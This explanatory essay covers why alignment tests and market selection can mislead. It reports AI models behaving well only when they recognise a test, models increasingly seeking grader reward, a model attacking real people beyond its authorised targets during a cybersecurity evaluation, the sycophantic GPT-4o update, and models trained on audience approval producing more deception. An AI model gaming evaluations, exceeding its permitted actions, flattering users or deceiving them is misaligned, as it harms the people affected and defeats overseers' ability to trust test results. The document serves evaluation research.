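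Researchers can look for blind spots in an alignment test by training some models to misbehave and counting how many the test catches. If it catches all of 100 such models, it probably misses fewer than 3% of models like them. But deliberately misaligned models may be easier to catch than those that become misaligned by accident, and a test could reliably detect one form of misalignment and miss another completely.

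### Models that recognise the test

Many alignment tests could fail in the same way if models can recognise when they are being tested. When a model behaves well only because it detects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. This is an adversarial effect, because the model being evaluated responds to the measure. The effect is worst among the top scorers, since the models that adapt best to the test get the highest scores.

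An aligned model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and behave as it would have anyway, but a misaligned model that notices can get the same score by behaving well to pass. Suppose half of all misaligned models recognise the test and pass, while the test still catches 90% of the rest. If 10% of models are aligned, passing now raises the chance that a model is aligned only to 15%, and failing still lowers it to 2.4%. Test recognition therefore makes good results much less informative but has little effect on how informative bad ones are.

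Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has worked with OpenAI to study how this kind of reasoning develops. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is working in. For example, a model that wonders whether hidden tests will check its code is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is in an evaluation.

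Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The training aimed only to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests. Even so, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere. In one environment, metagaming became more common even though the reasoning did not get longer.

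More metagaming didn't necessarily improve the model's behaviour. In several environments the model misbehaved as often as before, or more often, partly because it can guess wrongly about what a test rewards. So at that stage, test recognition wasn't producing many models that passed tests without being aligned. The risk comes later, if alignment training teaches the model to guess correctly instead of teaching it to care about the right things.

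It is hard to tell the two apart in the released version of o3. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 0.7% at release, while metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to put its reasoning about oversight into words. In another scenario, where the model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

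In a later study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking without relying on the model's written reasoning. Reward-seeking is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the two styles were swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style that graders reward in its own documents, the model is seeking reward.

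Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of o3's capabilities training, again before safety training. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its response to other authorities changed much less. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. Some documents described graders that rewarded finishing a task by any means, and others described graders that rewarded admitting failure. The difference between these documents had little effect on the model's honesty early in training but a large effect late in training.

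The researchers checked that the method measured what they intended by trying it on an open model that another group had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The gap between the two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained in the same way changed much less, which matched the other group's view that it had learned the behavior less thoroughly.

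Neither study shows that the released o3 was misaligned, because most of the measurements come from earlier versions. But they suggest that ordinary capabilities training can produce models whose good behaviour depends on the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that, when this happens, a good score on an alignment test no longer distinguishes aligned models from those that will behave badly elsewhere. Further training against misbehaviour may not help, since it might change only what the model believes graders want.

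### Why newer Claude models misbehaved less

The same uncertainty affects a large fall in misbehaviour that UK AISI reported in October 2026. The work began with an incident in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of the model's 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

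Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person.

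Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their conduct depended on the wording of the question. Still, most of them would have passed a test that only asked about right and wrong but failed a test of their conduct. That is a good reason to use both tests, and to give more weight to conduct when the results disagree.

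The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which the model had a permitted target but could attack an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the full attack | Main reason for not attacking, in the model's written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
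| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Someone choosing by score alone would rank GPT-5.5 equal to Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a similar but more capable model might have attacked.

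The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. The news site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. The newer models' written reasoning supports this, since they mainly declined on the grounds that attacking was harmful or not permitted.

The other explanation is that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, whereas the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. They were also better at identifying the test's purpose when the researchers asked them afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

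If Claude Opus 5 never attacked when it recognised the test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs for recognition alone to bring its rate down from 60% to 1%. That is possible, especially if models can recognise tests without mentioning it, but 98% is a high rate. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, though these figures are not enough to tell how much.

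Comparing runs where a model suspected a test with runs where it did not would help only if the model's written reasoning reliably shows whether it suspected one. A stronger check would be to change what the model believes about its graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether the attacks return.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model look worse than it would in actual use, because it might attack if it thinks that nothing in its environment is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often citing evidence that did not support this.

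### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic has acknowledged the danger of training on its own measures. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses "contamination or 'Goodharting'" as a risk in training. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to think that its models were unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. These include experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, how the company trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment.

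Several grounds are better than one, but they may not be independent. For example, experience with earlier models adds little if Anthropic judged those models with tests that had the same blind spot. Anthropic itself lists the related limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers ran no tests for it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

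METR calls the review "relatively lightweight" and expects future reviews to have different terms. The reviewers began work before Anthropic announced an update on independent evaluators, and they had less access to information than that announcement describes. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can check its reasoning but are unlikely to find a blind spot in the tests behind it. To find one, they would need to test the models themselves, preferably with methods the company had not used.

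## Market replacement over many rounds

Customers also choose between AI models, and developers withdraw the ones that too few people want. Competition that repeatedly replaces the worst performers leaves better competitors if luck changes from round to round. But if each competitor's luck persists, later rounds can reverse the earlier gains, even while the survivors' measured performance keeps rising.

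### The case for market selection

Economists have used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that every business decision has a range of possible outcomes, so a manager cannot know which will be most profitable. He argued that economists can still predict what kinds of firm will survive, because profitable firms stay in business and loss-making ones disappear, whatever the reasons for their results. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving.

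Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms prosper when their behaviour happens to match profit maximisation and lose resources when it does not, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised profit. He wrote that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

Alchian made a weaker claim, that a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is slow. He also warned that long survival does not prove skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand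 years if the players left the game to their heirs.

Later work found other limits. Blume and Easley describe a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. Firms that maximise profit then grow fastest and come to dominate. But growing firms can change prices and therefore which firms are most profitable, and inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that maximising expected profit isn't the best way to survive, because firms that do so pay out so much to their owners that a run of losses can bankrupt them.

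### Fifty firms with lasting luck

Denrell and colleagues left out all these complications and still found that selection could stop working. They simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm has either high skill (1) or low skill (0), with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus an error. In every period, five new firms, each with a 50% chance of high skill, replace the five worst performers. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 10,000 times, with 100 periods per run.

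In the first version, each firm draws its error once, when it enters the market, and keeps it. The share of high-skill firms keeps rising if the errors are normally distributed, but if they follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution from the earlier section (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share rises at first and then falls back to about half. In the second version, every firm draws a new error each period, and the share rises with either distribution.

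The next table shows the same contrast in a simpler case, where a single very large group of firms loses its worst tenth each round and no new firms enter. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed error is the same as in the simulation.

| Rounds survived | High-skill share, persistent normal error | High-skill share, persistent heavy-tailed error | High-skill share, fresh normal error | High-skill share, fresh heavy-tailed error |
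|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 66% | 61% | 72% | 54% |
| 10 | 75% | 67% | 91% | 58% |
| 20 | 86% | 59% | over 99% | 67% |
| 50 | 96% | 50% | over 99.9% | 87% |

With a persistent heavy-tailed error, the share peaks at two thirds after about nine rounds. Someone choosing a firm to imitate would do better with one that had survived 10 rounds than one that had survived 50. When the heavy-tailed error is drawn anew each round, the share keeps improving, but slowly, because skilled firms have disastrous rounds almost as often as unskilled ones.

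### One test or many

A firm with a persistent error performs the same in every round. The performance needed to survive keeps rising, so a firm that passes the latest round must have passed all the earlier ones. Surviving 50 rounds therefore shows only that the firm's performance was in the top 0.5% when it entered. The number of rounds matters only because it determines how many firms remain. If half the firms exited each round instead of a tenth, the high-skill share would be 65% after two rounds and 52% after five.

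With fresh errors, each round is a separate test, and the results multiply:

odds of high skill after t rounds = starting odds × product over all t rounds of P(survive | high skill) / P(survive | low skill).

Every ratio in the product is above 1, because a high-skill firm always needs one point less luck to survive than a low-skill firm. Denrell and colleagues use this reasoning to prove their first theorem, which says that the high-skill share rises in every round if errors are drawn afresh each round from any continuous distribution. Surviving the last round may take such extreme luck that it is only weak evidence of skill, but the firm has also survived the earlier, more informative rounds.

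Their second theorem covers persistent errors. The first round always raises the high-skill share. What happens later depends on the hazard rate of the error,

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)),

where f is the density of the error and F(x) is the chance that the error is at most x. The hazard rate measures how densely the firms that have survived a cutoff are packed just above it. If survival requires a performance of c, the low-skill firms closest to failing have an error of c and the high-skill ones have an error of c − 1. As the cutoff rises slightly, low-skill firms therefore fail at the rate h(c) and high-skill firms at the rate h(c − 1). Selection helps while the first rate is higher.

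For example, suppose the cutoff rises from 3 to 3.1. With a normal error, 28% of the remaining low-skill firms fail, compared with 21% of the remaining high-skill firms. With the heavy-tailed error, 3% of the low-skill firms fail, compared with 4% of the high-skill firms. A low-skill firm needs a large error to survive this long, and under heavy tails most errors that large are much larger than necessary. A larger share of the high-skill survivors are close to the cutoff, because they could survive earlier rounds with smaller errors.

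The hazard rate always rises for normal, uniform and logistic errors, so selection keeps helping. It eventually falls for log-normal and Cauchy errors, so the high-skill share eventually falls too. For Laplace errors, the hazard rate becomes constant and the share levels off.

A third theorem is that the share returns all the way to half if and only if the error is long-tailed, the same condition as for the single cutoff described earlier.

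These theorems assume only two levels of skill. For any other distribution of skill, Denrell and colleagues prove that average skill keeps rising if the error's hazard rate is increasing. They could not prove when average skill must eventually fall. In a simulation with normally distributed skill and the heavy-tailed error, average skill rose and then fell. They conjecture that it keeps rising if skill and error both have heavy tails. This conjecture fits Thomas and Kwa's earlier theorem, in which the gain vanishes only if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality.

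### Luck that accumulates or fades

Because few firms perform exactly the same every year, Denrell and colleagues also simulated a random walk, in which each period's performance is the previous period's performance plus a new heavy-tailed error. They tried replacing 20% and 35% of firms per period and found that the high-skill share eventually declines if enough firms are replaced. New luck each period therefore doesn't make selection reliable if firms also keep their old luck.

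The next version of the model multiplies a firm's previous performance by b before adding the new error, so that past results count for less over time. With 35% of firms replaced each period, the share of high-skill firms eventually fell when b was 0.9, but rose and levelled off when b was 0.8.

Both versions may understate what selection can do, because they add skill only once, when a firm enters, but add new luck every period. When b is 0.8, only 11% of a firm's skill advantage is left after ten periods. A skilled firm would normally keep making better products, so its advantage should grow, or at least be renewed each period, as its luck is.

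The decline still occurred when newcomers had a 90% chance of copying a survivor's skill, but not when they always copied it. It also occurred when worse performers were only more likely to leave, as long as survival depended strongly enough on performance. In another version, no firm left, but firms performing above the market average grew by 10% each period and those below it shrank by 10%. In that version, high-skill firms' market share rose and then fell when errors were heavy-tailed. The decline disappeared when firms had to pass a fixed standard instead of outperforming their rivals, because the cutoff then stopped rising.

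Average performance rises throughout, so someone who cares only about performance can ignore the decline in skill, but it matters to anyone who wants to copy the survivors' methods or needs them to do something new where their old luck doesn't help. Denrell and colleagues suggest that this decline could explain why, in one study, firms produced more patents as they aged but other firms eventually cited their new patents less. The usual explanation is that old firms' knowledge goes out of date, and the pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right.

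### Which errors last when customers judge AI models

For an AI model, quality might mean how well it serves its users, and performance might mean how much customers like it. Some of the difference between the two is random error that changes over time. One person happens to ask questions that the model answers well, another asks about its weakest subject, and next month both bring different tasks. A popular model has so many users that most of this error averages out.

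Other errors are the same for nearly everyone, so adding more users won't correct them. People may enjoy a model's warm, confident manner whether or not its answers are right. The model may also make mistakes that users cannot see, such as inventing facts in a field they don't know or leaving security holes in a program that appears to work.

Suppose each user's judgement of a model is the sum of the model's quality, its lasting appeal and a fresh random error. Quality and appeal are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1 across models, while the error has a standard deviation of 5. A single user's judgement then has a correlation of 0.19 with quality. Averaging over 100 users raises the correlation to 0.67, and averaging over 10,000 raises it to 0.71. Adding more users after that has almost no effect, because nearly all the remaining error comes from lasting appeal, which affects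 every user's judgement.

Competition between AI models may therefore be closer to a single test than to many. But quality would decline as it did in the simulation only if the error also had heavy tails. Unlike ratings, sales don't have a limited range, and they can be very uneven if people choose a model because others already use it. Denrell and colleagues say their result likely applies to products chosen this way, because early popularity can matter more than a firm's ability to develop good products.

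The comparison with the simulation is loose in other ways. Newcomers in the simulation draw a new error, whereas a new AI model often comes from the same company, data and training methods as the one it replaces, so it can inherit a fault that customers never noticed. But some hidden faults become visible. A security hole may lead to a break-in months later, which gives customers who learn of it a new test of quality that doesn't depend on the model's manner.

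Persistent error can also do more harm to AI models than to the simulated firms. In the simulation, luck has no effect on skill, so the worst long-run outcome is that selection achieves nothing. But if a model pleases people by agreeing with their mistakes, the trait that raises its score also makes it worse. Selection can then leave models that are worse than average, as it did with the impostors in the earlier example.

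### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a model with this kind of fault on 24 and 25 April 2025, in an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, one of which added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

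Before release, the update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. In A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, the small group who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

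User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. The A/B tests could average out one person's mood or one unlucky question, but not a preference for agreement that many users shared. A larger A/B test would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing the problem. The expert testers' impressions were less precise but more useful, because the testers had different blind spots.

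The length of the test may also have mattered, because someone who enjoys a flattering answer today may trust the model less after a month of them. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first statement, which admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded from usage data, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Users' reactions thus helped to expose a fault they had also helped to create. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

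The episode shows that a worse model can get more user approval than a better one, at least briefly. It isn't evidence of how competition works over many rounds, because OpenAI was choosing between versions of its own model and reversed the choice within days.

### Training on an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. Two open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred.

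The researchers trained each model on the messages that won a majority. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. They tested the models on 1,024 new items in each setting and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%.

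| Model and setting | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
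| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts also rose for both models. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to be truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The clear exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter while its win rate rose.

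Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The largest, Qwen's 189% rise on social media, amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. In two of the three settings, the figures in the paper's abstract combine results from different training runs. For example, the abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain comes from Llama trained only on the winning messages, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

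People, like the simulated audience, preferred the trained model's sales pitches. El and Zou showed them pairs of pitches, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the win rate in the simulation. The test covered only sales, so it doesn't show whether people would also prefer the posts that contained more disinformation.

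The experiment trains models on approval, which can change a model much more than choosing between finished models does. Picking the better of two messages can at most double how often any kind of message appears. If 1.7% of Qwen's original posts contained disinformation, at most 3.3% of the winning posts could have, assuming the training stories were similar to the test stories. But the trained model produced disinformation in 4.0% of its posts without text feedback and 4.8% with it, so training must have done more than reproduce the audience's choices. Comparing trained models with untrained ones cannot separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of further training on a model's own messages.

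The mechanism could still operate in a market, because a company that trains each new model on what customers liked about the last one can carry persistent errors forward and amplify them. Customers who only choose among existing models cannot create a new fault this way, although they can reward the company whose model has it.

### Selecting on an alignment score

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies what happens when models that score higher on an alignment test are more likely to be copied in each generation. A parameter β sets how strongly the score affects that chance. Each model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a signal, meaning how good it looks on the test. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative.

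In the simplest version, value and signal follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and descendants are exact copies. Test quality makes a large difference. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the final share of deceptive beliefs falls from 35% to zero and average true value rises from about zero to 0.40. Selection strength makes little difference, with the deceptive share staying between 19% and 21% for every value of β Eicher tried.

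The simulation doesn't show that selecting harder is safe. Models are copied exactly, so no new beliefs appear after the first generation, and descendants of a few models soon take over. Stronger selection mainly speeds this up. The outcome depends largely on chance and the initial mix of beliefs, so the simulation cannot show what stronger selection would do if new variants could appear.

One version of Eicher's model has three groups of beliefs. Benign beliefs have an average value of 0.7 and an average signal of 0.7. Neutral beliefs have an average value of 0.1 and an average signal of 0.2. Deceptive beliefs have an average value of −0.7 but the same average signal as benign ones. When 10% of the initial beliefs are deceptive, 32% of the final beliefs are deceptive.

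The 10% and 32% figures measure different things, so they don't show a threefold increase. The 10% is the size of one group, while the 32% counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, including many neutral ones. If values and signals vary independently within each group with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 90% of beliefs are half benign and half neutral, about 24% of all beliefs would count as deceptive before any selection. When the deceptive group starts at 50%, the final share is 55%, which also suggests a modest increase.

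The share of deceptive beliefs can rise without models getting worse. In the simplest version with ρ at 0, the share should start at 25%, because half of all beliefs have a positive signal and half of those have a negative value. It ends at 35% because selection favours positive signals, yet average true value barely changes. Selection has replaced bad beliefs that looked bad with bad beliefs that look good, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect but doesn't make the models more harmful overall.

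When Eicher allowed random new beliefs to enter in each generation, stronger selection raised test scores to 0.96 at the highest β, compared with 0.70 without new beliefs. Average true value fell from −0.06 to −0.08 as β rose from 1 to 15. The loss is small, but one would expect this pattern when selection keeps finding variants that look good on a test that cannot distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones.

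Eicher also tried changing the test over time. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs alone lowered average true value by 0.06. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with new beliefs worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 9 points and raising true value by 0.12, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.
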